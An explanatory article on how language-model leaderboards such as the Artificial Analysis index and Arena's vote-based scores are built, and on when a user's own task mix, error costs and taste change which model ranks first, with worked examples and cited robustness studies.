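# When a language model leaderboard and one user's own ranking disagree

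## What is a leaderboard ranking, and what is one user's ranking?

A language model leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by one score. The score is some kind of average, either over a set of test tasks or over the votes of many people who have compared the models' answers. People who need a model often pick the one at the top, but their own tasks and preferences may differ from the average. For example, a lawyer who checks contracts and a hobbyist who writes stories send different requests, face different consequences when an answer is wrong, and like different prose, so the top model may not be the best one for either of them.

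### Averages of test scores

The simplest kind of leaderboard gives every model the same tests and averages the results. One example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. If $x_{m,k}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that test (the weights add up to 1), then

$$\text{Index}(m) = \sum_k w_k \, x_{m,k}.$$

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026 with these weights, and with these models in the lead on each test:

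| Category | Test | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (reasoning over long documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
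| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (recall of facts without inventing them) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

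Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, ahead of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Claude led only three of the nine tests. GPT-6 Astra beat it on both science tests, by 63% to 59% and by 72% to 61%, so Claude's one-point lead depends on how much weight the science tests get.

The company chooses these weights and revises them as models improve. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, removed a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve, and moved weight towards private questions. Version 5 then added more tests and removed three others. With that change, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that its maker offers for download) grew from 3 points to 12. That figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its maker had not yet released it for download. The best models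 that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader.

An index's makers also choose how to scale each test. AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Dividing by a smaller number would spread the models further apart on that test and give it more influence on the total at the same nominal weight. The company warns that its index "may not apply directly to every use case".

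### Fits to people's votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for neither. Each comparison is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, votes from people who already know the names do not count, and Arena draws a new pair of models after each vote. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

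Hardly any visitor meets more than a few of those 427 models, and some models face stronger opponents than others, so a plain count of wins would mislead. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It assigns each model a single strength $\theta$ and supposes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

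Arena then searches for the strengths that make the votes it has collected most probable. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, write this fit as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{t} \frac{\log P(a_t \text{ beats } b_t)}{q_t},$$

where $a_t$ won battle $t$, $b_t$ lost it, and $q_t$ is the probability that the platform picks that pair. Arena prefers pairs that will reduce its uncertainty most, and dividing by this probability keeps the pairs it shows often from dominating the result. LMArena, as the company then called itself, published the ranking code as a free package, Arena-Rank, so outsiders can run the same kind of fit on the battles it has released.

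The familiar four-digit scores are the same strengths on another scale. Multiplying $\theta$ by about 174 (that is, 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant gives a score $R$, for which

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of them. The higher-scoring model has about a 52% chance of winning with a gap of 15 points, 64% with a gap of 100, and 91% with a gap of 400.

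Arena began in 2023 with the Elo system from chess, and news reports still call its scores Elo ratings. Elo uses the same win probability but updates the ratings after every battle. If $E_A$ is the predicted chance that A wins, and $S_A$ is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), then

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

and B loses whatever A gains. The step size $K$ sets how far one result moves a rating. This makes the order of the battles matter. Suppose two models start at 1,500 with $K = 32$ and each beats the other once. Whichever won the second battle finishes at about 1,501.5 and the other at 1,498.5, although their records are identical; a Bradley-Terry fit would put them level. In chess the extra weight on recent games makes sense, because players improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave two reasons for abandoning it: most language models do not change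 once released, and the platform has the full history of battles to hand. LMSYS, the group that started Arena, accordingly switched to Bradley-Terry, with a tie counting as half a win and half a loss. Makers of commercial models can still alter them without notice, and the fit cannot allow for that.

An Arena score also has weights, but nobody sets them explicitly. They depend on who votes and what they ask. On the same November date, Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 votes on prompts about software and IT services, a third of the total. The mix also changes when Arena collects votes differently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May the platform began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles, and that these lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena had to correct these votes for two biases, towards the answer on the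 left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the chat. It does not correct for differences between voters. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that the scoring model treats every vote as if it came from one generic person, so a 52% win rate looks the same whether all voters are nearly indifferent or two firm camps are almost equal in size.

### How close the leading models are

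In the first week of September 2026 the ten best text models on Arena lay within 15 points of each other, from 1,507 down to 1,492, in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings. By the end of November the range had grown to 26 points. IT之家 gives these scores for the week of 23 to 29 November, with Arena's margins of error:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
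| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
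| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses on an answer. The first model's 26-point lead over the tenth gives it only about a 54% chance of winning a battle between them. Qwen 3.8 Max, in 26th place with 1,484, would win about 44 of every 100 battles against the leader. Claude Fable 5, which led in September, had lost three points by November and dropped to sixth because five newer models had entered above it.

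With gaps this small, some of the order is due to chance, so Arena publishes a rank spread beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Gemini 4 Carbon's lower limit is 1,517, and three other models in the table have upper limits above that, so its true rank could be anywhere from first to fourth.

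The two leaderboards also disagree with each other by far more than a few places. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five positions, and Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Arena's text board a month later, Argon was 13 points ahead of Opus 5.5, and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. Effort settings differed between the boards, but the main difference is what each one averages, so there is no single average for a user's ranking to differ from.

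### One user's ranking

A user's own ranking depends first on their task mix, the share of their requests that falls into each kind of task. Artificial Analysis has worked out possible mixes for several professions. In its index for legal work, legal knowledge has 30% of the weight and coding has none, while coding has 25% in the general index. In its index for strategy and operations, the test of workflows across business apps has 35%, compared with 5% in the general index. These mixes are still averages over a profession, and a particular lawyer may do little of what the typical lawyer does.

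An error cost is what one mistake on a given kind of task costs the user, in money or another common unit. Suppose four in five of a user's requests are for emails and the rest are for contract checks. If a bad email costs €1 to fix and a missed clause costs €200, contract checks account for about 98% of the money at stake. Benchmarks already include error costs, usually implicitly in their scoring rules. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any blocking check, however good the rest is. The general index gives 5% of its weight to not making up facts, while the legal index gives it 15% because an invented case citation can do a lawyer real harm.

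Finally, a user's ranking depends on taste. When two answers are both correct, a user may still prefer the one that is shorter, warmer or free of bullet points. Most benchmarks don't measure this. Arena's votes largely reflect taste, but they pool the tastes of everyone who voted. Arena then adjusts its statistical fit for features of style, which doesn't help a user who cares about those features.

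A user who knows all three can give each model a single number and sort the models by it. This ranking doesn't include price. Among Arena's ten leading text models, the median cost per task ranges from $0.03 to $0.46, so a user who agrees entirely with the leaderboard about quality may still sensibly buy a cheaper model.

### Reversals, and what they cost

A rank reversal is a pair of models that the leaderboard puts in one order and the user's own scoring puts in the opposite order. Some reversals change which model the user should choose. On Arena's text board for late November, Gemini 4 Carbon is first and Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth, 25 points behind. On Arena's web development board, Fable 5.2 is first with 1,822 points and Carbon is fourth with 1,769, which gives Fable about a 58% chance of beating Carbon. (Fable ran at slightly different effort settings on the two boards.) The two models'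 margins of error do not overlap on either board, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Someone who only builds websites, and who judges them as Arena's voters do, would be wrong to choose the text board's leader.

Other reversals do not change which model a user would choose. When Arena restricts its text board to software and IT prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 (High) moves from tenth to fifth and overtakes Claude Opus 5.5, which falls from fifth to ninth. Gemini 4 Carbon stays first, by a single point, so a programmer who wants only the best model would choose it from either ranking.

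Rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree, is therefore a poor guide to whether a user should switch. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For the ten models that lead on software prompts, 38 of the 45 pairs are in the same order on the full text board and 7 are not, which gives a tau of 0.69, and the first choice is the same on both boards. If the boards had differed only by a swap of first and second place, tau would have been higher, at 0.96, but the first choice would have been different.

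Regret is how much a user loses by taking the leaderboard's top model instead of the model that is best for them. It is zero when the two are the same model, however much the rest of the ranking differs, and it can be close to zero when they differ if the user finds them almost equally good. To work out a user's regret, we first need to know when replacing the average's weights with that user's weights changes which model is best.

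## When does changing the weights change the winner?

Suppose a user is choosing between two models, A and B, and knows how often each of them gets each kind of task wrong. Let $p_k$ be the share of the user's requests that belong to task $k$, $c_k$ the error cost on that task, and $e_{m,k}$ the error rate of model $m$ on it. The model's cost-weighted loss is what its mistakes cost the user per request, on average:

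$$L(m) = \sum_k p_k \, c_k \, e_{m,k}.$$

The better model is the one with the smaller loss. Subtracting B's loss from A's gives

$$L(A) - L(B) = \sum_k p_k \, c_k \, (e_{A,k} - e_{B,k}),$$

so B is better for this user exactly when the sum on the right is positive. Tasks on which B makes fewer mistakes push the sum up, and tasks on which A makes fewer push it down. A task on which the two models are equally bad has no effect, however much its mistakes cost.

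A leaderboard that averages test scores compares models with a sum of the same form, except that its own weights $w_k$ stand where the user has $p_k c_k$. For A to lead on the leaderboard while B is better for the user, the two sums must have opposite signs:

$$\sum_k w_k \, (e_{A,k} - e_{B,k}) \;<\; 0 \;<\; \sum_k p_k \, c_k \, (e_{A,k} - e_{B,k}).$$

Task share and error cost enter only as a product. A task that makes up 1% of requests and costs $100 per mistake counts exactly as much as one that makes up half of them and costs $2. Doubling every error cost doubles both losses and leaves the winner the same, so the user needs to know only how the costs compare with each other. (The loss leaves out what each model costs to run and what happens when a model declines to answer, but a user can add terms for both.)

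### Drafting, code and tax

Take two invented models and three kinds of task:

| Task | A's error rate | B's error rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 5% | 10% | −5 points |
| Code | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| Tax questions | 12% | 6% | +6 points |
| Plain average | 9% | 10% | −1 point |

A leaderboard with equal weights puts A first. One user's requests might be 50% drafting, 20% code and 30% tax questions. If every mistake is equally bad for this user, A is still better, with mistakes on 8.1% of requests compared with 9.6% for B. The gap is wider than on the leaderboard because half of the requests are for drafting, where A is strong.

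Mistakes rarely cost the same, though. Suppose a bad draft costs $1, a coding mistake $5 and a wrong tax answer $40. Then

$$L(A) = 0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.05 + 0.2 \cdot 5 \cdot 0.10 + 0.3 \cdot 40 \cdot 0.12 = 1.565,$$

$$L(B) = 0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.10 + 0.2 \cdot 5 \cdot 0.14 + 0.3 \cdot 40 \cdot 0.06 = 0.91.$$

B is now better by about 65 cents a request, or $655 over a thousand requests, and that is the user's regret from following the leaderboard. Rescaling the products of share and cost so that they add up to 100% shows why:

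| | Drafting | Code | Tax | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | A |
| User's weights, equal costs | 50% | 20% | 30% | A |
| User's weights, with error costs | 3.7% | 7.4% | 88.9% | B |

Let $c$ be the cost of a tax mistake, with the other costs held fixed. Per request, A saves the user $0.5 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.05 + 0.2 \cdot 5 \cdot 0.04 = 0.065$ on drafting and code, and B saves $0.3 \cdot 0.06 \cdot c = 0.018c$ on tax, so B wins when $c$ is more than about $3.61. This is less than the cost of a coding mistake, so B can win even when tax mistakes aren't the most expensive kind. The user doesn't need an accurate figure to choose B, because it's enough to know that a wrong tax answer costs between $20 and $100.

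The break-even cost also depends on the task mix. If tax questions were only 3% of requests, with drafting and code in the same proportion as before, the break-even cost would rise to about $50, so A would again be the better model at $40 a mistake.

### The boundary between A's users and B's users

With only two kinds of task, whether a user should choose A or B depends on how much of their work is of each kind. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) gives an example from a test of how well models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b, a small model from Meta, succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama is 8 points ahead on easy questions and 9 behind on hard ones, so Mistral wins overall when more than 8/17 of the questions, about 47%, are hard. Mistral leads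 by only half a point on an even split, and a slightly larger share of easy questions would put Llama ahead.

With three tasks the boundary is a line. In the tax example, B wins when

$$6\,v_{\text{tax}} > 5\,v_{\text{drafting}} + 4\,v_{\text{code}},$$

where the $v$'s are the user's weights, rescaled to add up to 1. Imagine every possible set of weights as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for users who care only about drafting, only about code or only about tax. A straight line cuts off the tax corner. It meets one side where tax has 40% of the weight and code the rest, and the other side where tax has about 45% and drafting the rest. Anyone with less than 40% of their weight on tax should choose A, and anyone with more than 45.5% should choose B. In between, the choice depends on how the rest divides between drafting and code.

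B's corner covers about 33% of the triangle. So although B is behind on the leaderboard, it would be the better model for about a third of users if their weights were spread evenly over all the possibilities. (Nobody knows how real users' weights are spread.)

With more than three tasks, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. It stays flat because the difference in loss is a weighted sum, so if a user's weights shift steadily in one direction, the winner between two models with fixed error rates can change at most once. For example, if B overtakes A when the cost of a tax mistake reaches $5, B also wins at $500.

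### When no weights can reverse the order

If A makes no more mistakes than B on any task, and fewer on at least one, A dominates B. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, so no positive weights can make B better. But if B is better on even one task, B is the better choice for a user who cares about almost nothing else. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved that for any index that takes a weighted average, the ranking of two options stays the same under every choice of weights exactly when one of them is at least as good on every dimension.

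Rescaling an index's components, as Artificial Analysis does when it converts ratings into percentages, can't create or remove dominance as long as the models stay in the same order on each test.

The gap between two overall scores does not show whether one option is ahead on every component. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) examined the Human Development Index, which then gave equal weight to countries' scores for health, education and income. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so no weights could put Sweden ahead. Ireland scored lower than Canada on health, and moving 5 percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two components was enough to put Canada ahead.

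Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, used votes Arena had collected up to July 2025 to calculate how often each of 35 text models beat the others in five categories: code, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following and everything else. They found that 32 of the 35 were dominated, meaning that another model had a higher win rate in all five categories. No weighting of these categories could have put any of those 32 first. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

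The result was different for models that search the web. Shan and colleagues sorted those votes by nine purposes a user might have, and 5 of 8 models remained undominated. That figure is less secure because it rests on about 120 votes per model and purpose, compared with more than 800 per model and category for the text models. With fewer votes, chance wins are more likely, and a chance win in one category is enough to keep a model from being dominated. Among models that handle images, 3 of 12 remained across eight categories.

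Shan and colleagues use a strict definition of dominance, under which one model must be better than another on every task. This differs from the ordinary definition only when models tie on a task. If two models tie on code and one is better at everything else, the ordinary definition rules out the weaker one. The strict definition keeps it, because a user who only writes code would get the same quality from either and might choose the weaker one on price.

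A model may also not be the best choice for any user, even when no rival dominates it. Suppose the tax example had a third model, C, with error rates of 8% on drafting, 12.5% on code and 9.5% on tax. C beats A on tax and beats B on the other two, so neither dominates it. But the average of A's and B's error rates is 7.5%, 12% and 9%, which is lower than C's on every task. So for any user, C's loss is higher than the average of A's and B's losses, and therefore higher than at least one of them, though which one depends on the user. C's average error rate on the leaderboard is 10%, the same as that of B, which is the best model for many users.

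### The same problem in older classifiers

Researchers who compared classifiers had worked out this geometry before language models had leaderboards. A classifier sorts cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest transactions, and it can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a fraud or raise a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write its expected cost as

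$$p_{\text{fraud}} \cdot c_{\text{miss}} \cdot (1 - TP) \; + \; p_{\text{honest}} \cdot c_{\text{alarm}} \cdot FP,$$

where $TP$ is the share of frauds that it catches and $FP$ the share of honest transactions that it flags. This is the cost-weighted loss with two tasks.

They plot each classifier as a point on a ROC graph (short for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection), with $FP$ on the horizontal axis and $TP$ on the vertical. A perfect classifier would be in the top left corner. For any one user, all the points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with the slope

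$$\frac{p_{\text{honest}} \cdot c_{\text{alarm}}}{p_{\text{fraud}} \cdot c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The best classifier for that user is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it slides down from the top left corner. Whatever the slope, that point is on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. A classifier inside the outline can never be the best, even if no single rival dominates it. The same is true of Model C in the tax example.

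Provost and Fawcett show that changing the costs alone can change which classifier is best. Their example has five negative cases for every positive one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the slope of the line is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the line touches a different classifier, even though no classifier's error rates have changed.

They then asked whether one classifier usually dominates, which would make the exercise unnecessary. Andrew Bradley had earlier compared six learning methods on six medical datasets and found no dominant method on any of them. In a study with Ron Kohavi, they found a dominant method on only one of ten standard datasets. Dominance is probably more common among language models with fixed error rates than these counts suggest. Most classifiers have an adjustable threshold for raising an alarm, so each method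 traces a curve on the graph and dominates only if it is at least as good as every other method along the entire curve.

With an adjustable threshold, the winner can also change more than once. On a dataset called Road, the winner changed once, at a slope of 0.38. If positive and negative cases were equally common, one method would be better when a miss counted more than about 2.6 times as much as a false alarm, and another would be better when it counted less. On a dataset called CRX, the lead switched between the same two methods three times as the slope rose.

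Provost and Fawcett advise keeping every classifier on the hull and choosing among them when the costs become clearer. A rough range of costs is often enough to choose one. If there are five negatives to each positive, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250, then the slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. In their example, the same classifier is best throughout that range. If the slope is only known to lie between 1/2 and 3, any of three classifiers could be best.

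Their method and the cost-weighted loss both treat all mistakes of one kind as equally harmful. This could mislead a user if A's wrong tax answers were mostly small slips and B's were mostly disastrous. They suggest weighting each test case in proportion to the harm a mistake on it would do.

### What makes a reversal likely

Whether a reversal is likely depends partly on how close the two models are on the leaderboard and how uneven their strengths are. Let $g$ be A's lead on the leaderboard and $m$ be B's largest lead on any single task. Now replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the leaderboard's weight with weight placed wherever it hurts A most, which is on B's best task. A's lead becomes $(1-\varepsilon)g - \varepsilon m$, and it disappears when

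$$\varepsilon = \frac{g}{g+m}.$$

Foster and colleagues propose this fraction as a measure of how robust a comparison is. In the tax example, $g$ is 1 point and $m$ is 6, so moving a seventh of the weight to tax produces a tie. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index was even less robust. GPT-6 Astra was 11 points ahead on one science test, so moving about a twelfth of the weight to that test would have erased the lead.

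Small gaps are common at the top of a ranking, where most users choose a model. Foster and colleagues found that 69.8% of the pairs among 177 countries in the Human Development Index kept their order whatever the weights, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten did. Similarly, in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their tone to a prompt, the same four models led under every combined score, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

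When two models are nearly tied, even random changes to the weights can reverse their order. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions in each of four older tests. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models changed places in about half of the draws. On a test of news summaries, there were almost no reversals. ANLI had 1,200 questions, and random weights rarely gave any one of them much influence, so the top two models must have been almost tied to begin with.

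The user's weights also have to differ enough from the leaderboard's, and on the right task. Someone whose requests and error costs are spread across tasks much as the leaderboard's are will get the same winner, even if the models' strengths are very uneven. Error costs can concentrate the weights much more than task shares can. A task's share of requests can at most triple, from a third to all of them, but one mistake can easily cost forty times as much as another. In the tax example, differences in error costs raised tax from 30% of the weight to 89%.

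Reversals are unlikely when a model that is better at one task tends to be better at the others. Most of the differences between two models then have the same sign, and dominance is common. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, ranked 304 models on a broad set of tests in Chinese under three sets of weights. The average model's rank moved by up to 11.4 places, a modest change among 304 models. On two older Chinese benchmarks, the same changes in weights moved it by about 5 places. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the scores are correlated. They argue that the older benchmarks mostly measure one general ability, while on their own tests the scores in professional fields had a correlation of only 0.26 with those in language and reasoning.

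Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, relate the share of safe comparisons in an index to how strongly its components are associated, and they note that this has implications for redundancy. If all of a leaderboard's tests produce nearly the same order, its ranking will hold under almost any weights, but each extra test adds little information. That stability doesn't help a user whose most expensive task is missing from the leaderboard. If B is better at tax questions but none of the tests resembles one, A may appear to dominate.

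## How often does a different task mix put another model first?

Most pairs of models keep their order when the task mix changes, and the exceptions are mostly pairs that were already close. Sometimes, though, a model from well down the leaderboard comes first at one kind of task. It is harder to say how often this affects real users, because researchers have mostly varied the mix by sorting prompts into topics, drawing random weights or leaving questions out, rather than by recording what people ask for in a normal month.

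### Arena's votes, sorted by topic

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, took 135,634 votes that Arena's visitors cast on 53 models between April and July 2025 and sorted them by topic. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 400 clusters and then, with help from another model, into 53 categories such as web frontend, law and travel. (The number of categories matches the number of models only by coincidence.) Within each category they ranked the models by the share of battles they won, ignoring ties. They then calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between that ranking and the one for all votes. These were the highest and lowest:

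| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, server and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. When Jung and colleagues had a language model suggest why voters preferred the winning answers, its explanations cited accuracy with structured data. Few Arena prompts require that, so it has little effect on a model's overall rank.

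The largest single departure was in mathematics, where MiniMax-M1 ranked first despite being 19th overall. It won 138 mathematics battles and lost 30. The researchers found that its win rate in mathematics was more than 8 standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since it would almost never produce a gap of more than 5 standard errors, even among the 2,809 possible combinations of a model and a category.

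Chance probably explains more of the smaller differences. The average category had about 2,560 votes, or about 70 decisive battles per model. With so few battles, a model with a long-run win rate of 50% can easily show 44% or 56%. The researchers smoothed the win rates to allow for small samples, but some of the gap between 0.60 and 1 must still be noise. They also repeated the sorting with different numbers of clusters. Of the prompts they compared, 86% stayed in the same group, either in categories that agreed closely with the overall ranking or in categories that did not. So the pattern does not depend much on where they drew the boundaries between topics. The repeated runs don't test for chance, though, because they all used the same votes.

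About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, so the overall ranking already leans towards people who write software. But it fits some of their work better than others. The ranking based on questions about servers and storage was almost identical to the overall ranking, while the one based on web frontend questions had the second-lowest correlation with it of all 53 categories.

These results seem to conflict with the dominance test by Shan, Ai and Ren, who used Arena votes from much the same period. Mathematics was one of their five categories, and a model that came first in it could not have been dominated, yet MiniMax-M1 was not among their three undominated models. They may have left it out because it had too few votes. Their text models each had more than 800 votes in every category, while MiniMax-M1 had only 168 decisive battles in mathematics.

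Each category ranking describes users who ask about only one topic. In the triangle of weights from the tax example, these users are at the corners. Someone who spends a fifth of their time on data processing and otherwise asks what Arena's visitors ask would get a ranking much closer to Arena's.

### Software engineering and the current leaders

Software engineering is a clear example of a task that changes which current model ranks first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. If the two scales could simply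 be averaged, the models would tie for a user who gave software engineering 40% of the weight and the general index 60%, and many programmers would give software engineering that much.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found a similar pattern with different tests. Its benchmark GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it "bad at software engineering". They chose domains where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A civil servant might therefore have as much reason as a programmer to doubt that the top-ranked model is the right one for their work.

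### Weightings that leave the leaders in place

Some rankings barely change when their makers reweight them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, tested 15 models as agents that handle NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something and may carry other rights, such as the right to rent it out. Some of the 213 test requests were possible and some were impossible, and in others the right response was to ask the user a question first. The headline score gives these three kinds equal weight. Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining the results from invented contracts with those from real contract code, and the same three models led each time:

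| Model | Headline score | Pooled across contracts | Six equal groups | Tasks solved, of 213 | With real code, of 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.941 | 202 | 126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.912 | 194 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 194 | 129 |

The three weightings differ less than they seem to, because each gives a third of the weight to requests that need a clarifying question. Only 13 of the 213 tasks are of this kind. Opus handled 11 of them correctly and DeepSeek handled 6. On the other 200 tasks, DeepSeek got 188 right and Opus got 183. The two models would score the same if about 6% of requests needed a question, so a user who writes clear instructions might do better with DeepSeek, which is third on the leaderboard, than with Opus.

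DeepSeek also solved more of the tasks with real contract code than GPT-6.1 Sol did, and Qwen3.8 Flash, sixth on the headline score, solved as many as DeepSeek. A difference of three tasks out of 134 could easily be luck, since each model tried each task only once. But it shows that the top three could change under weights that an ordinary user might have, even though the same three models stayed on top under the weights that Wang and colleagues tried. The top three did change with the marking, as Claude Haiku 5.5 overtook DeepSeek for third place when the researchers accepted replies that their checker had first rejected for their format and let the models continue from there.

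Ailem and colleagues' random weights often swapped the top two models on ANLI but hardly ever on news summaries. These weights also differ from any user's, because they gave each question its own random weight regardless of its topic. Statisticians use the same procedure, called the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate how much a result might change with a fresh sample of questions. So the experiment mostly measures whether the gap between two models is larger than sampling error.

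A user's weights move whole groups of questions together, which can change the result much more than weighting each question separately. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on a test of 1,200 questions, and only one of the two is right on a fifth of the questions. If each question gets a random weight, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and B overtakes A in about one draw in a hundred. Suppose instead that the questions fall into ten equal topics, and A's lead varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each topic gets a random weight, the standard deviation of the overall gap is about 3 points, and B overtakes A in about one draw in six.

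Ailem and colleagues also grouped questions into clusters that the same models tended to get right or wrong. They then either counted only one question from each cluster or weighted the questions by their distance from the cluster's centre. Some models moved by as many as five places, in rankings of at most 14 models. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

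### Near-ties are the fragile part

Leaving questions out can reverse an order even if the mix of topics stays the same. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama. Models from the favoured family get such a question right more often than their ability on the rest of the test would predict. Zheng and Yang split the models' publishers into two equal sets. They used the results of one set's models to select the half of the questions with the least favouritism, then ranked the other set's models on only those questions, with weights that preserved the original balance of topics and difficulty. They then swapped the sets and repeated the process.

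The rankings hardly changed overall. Among all pairs of models from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% switched places. Among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, many more did. For comparison, Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random selections of the same size and balance:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the chosen questions | Reversed by random questions (median) |
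|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely next events) | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the original order had no predictive value, half of the pairs would reverse. The rate on MMLU-Pro was close to that, so a lead of less than a point barely helped predict which model would do better on the chosen questions. On WinoGrande, random selections reversed as many near-ties as the chosen questions did, so the small gaps there were unstable however the questions were chosen.

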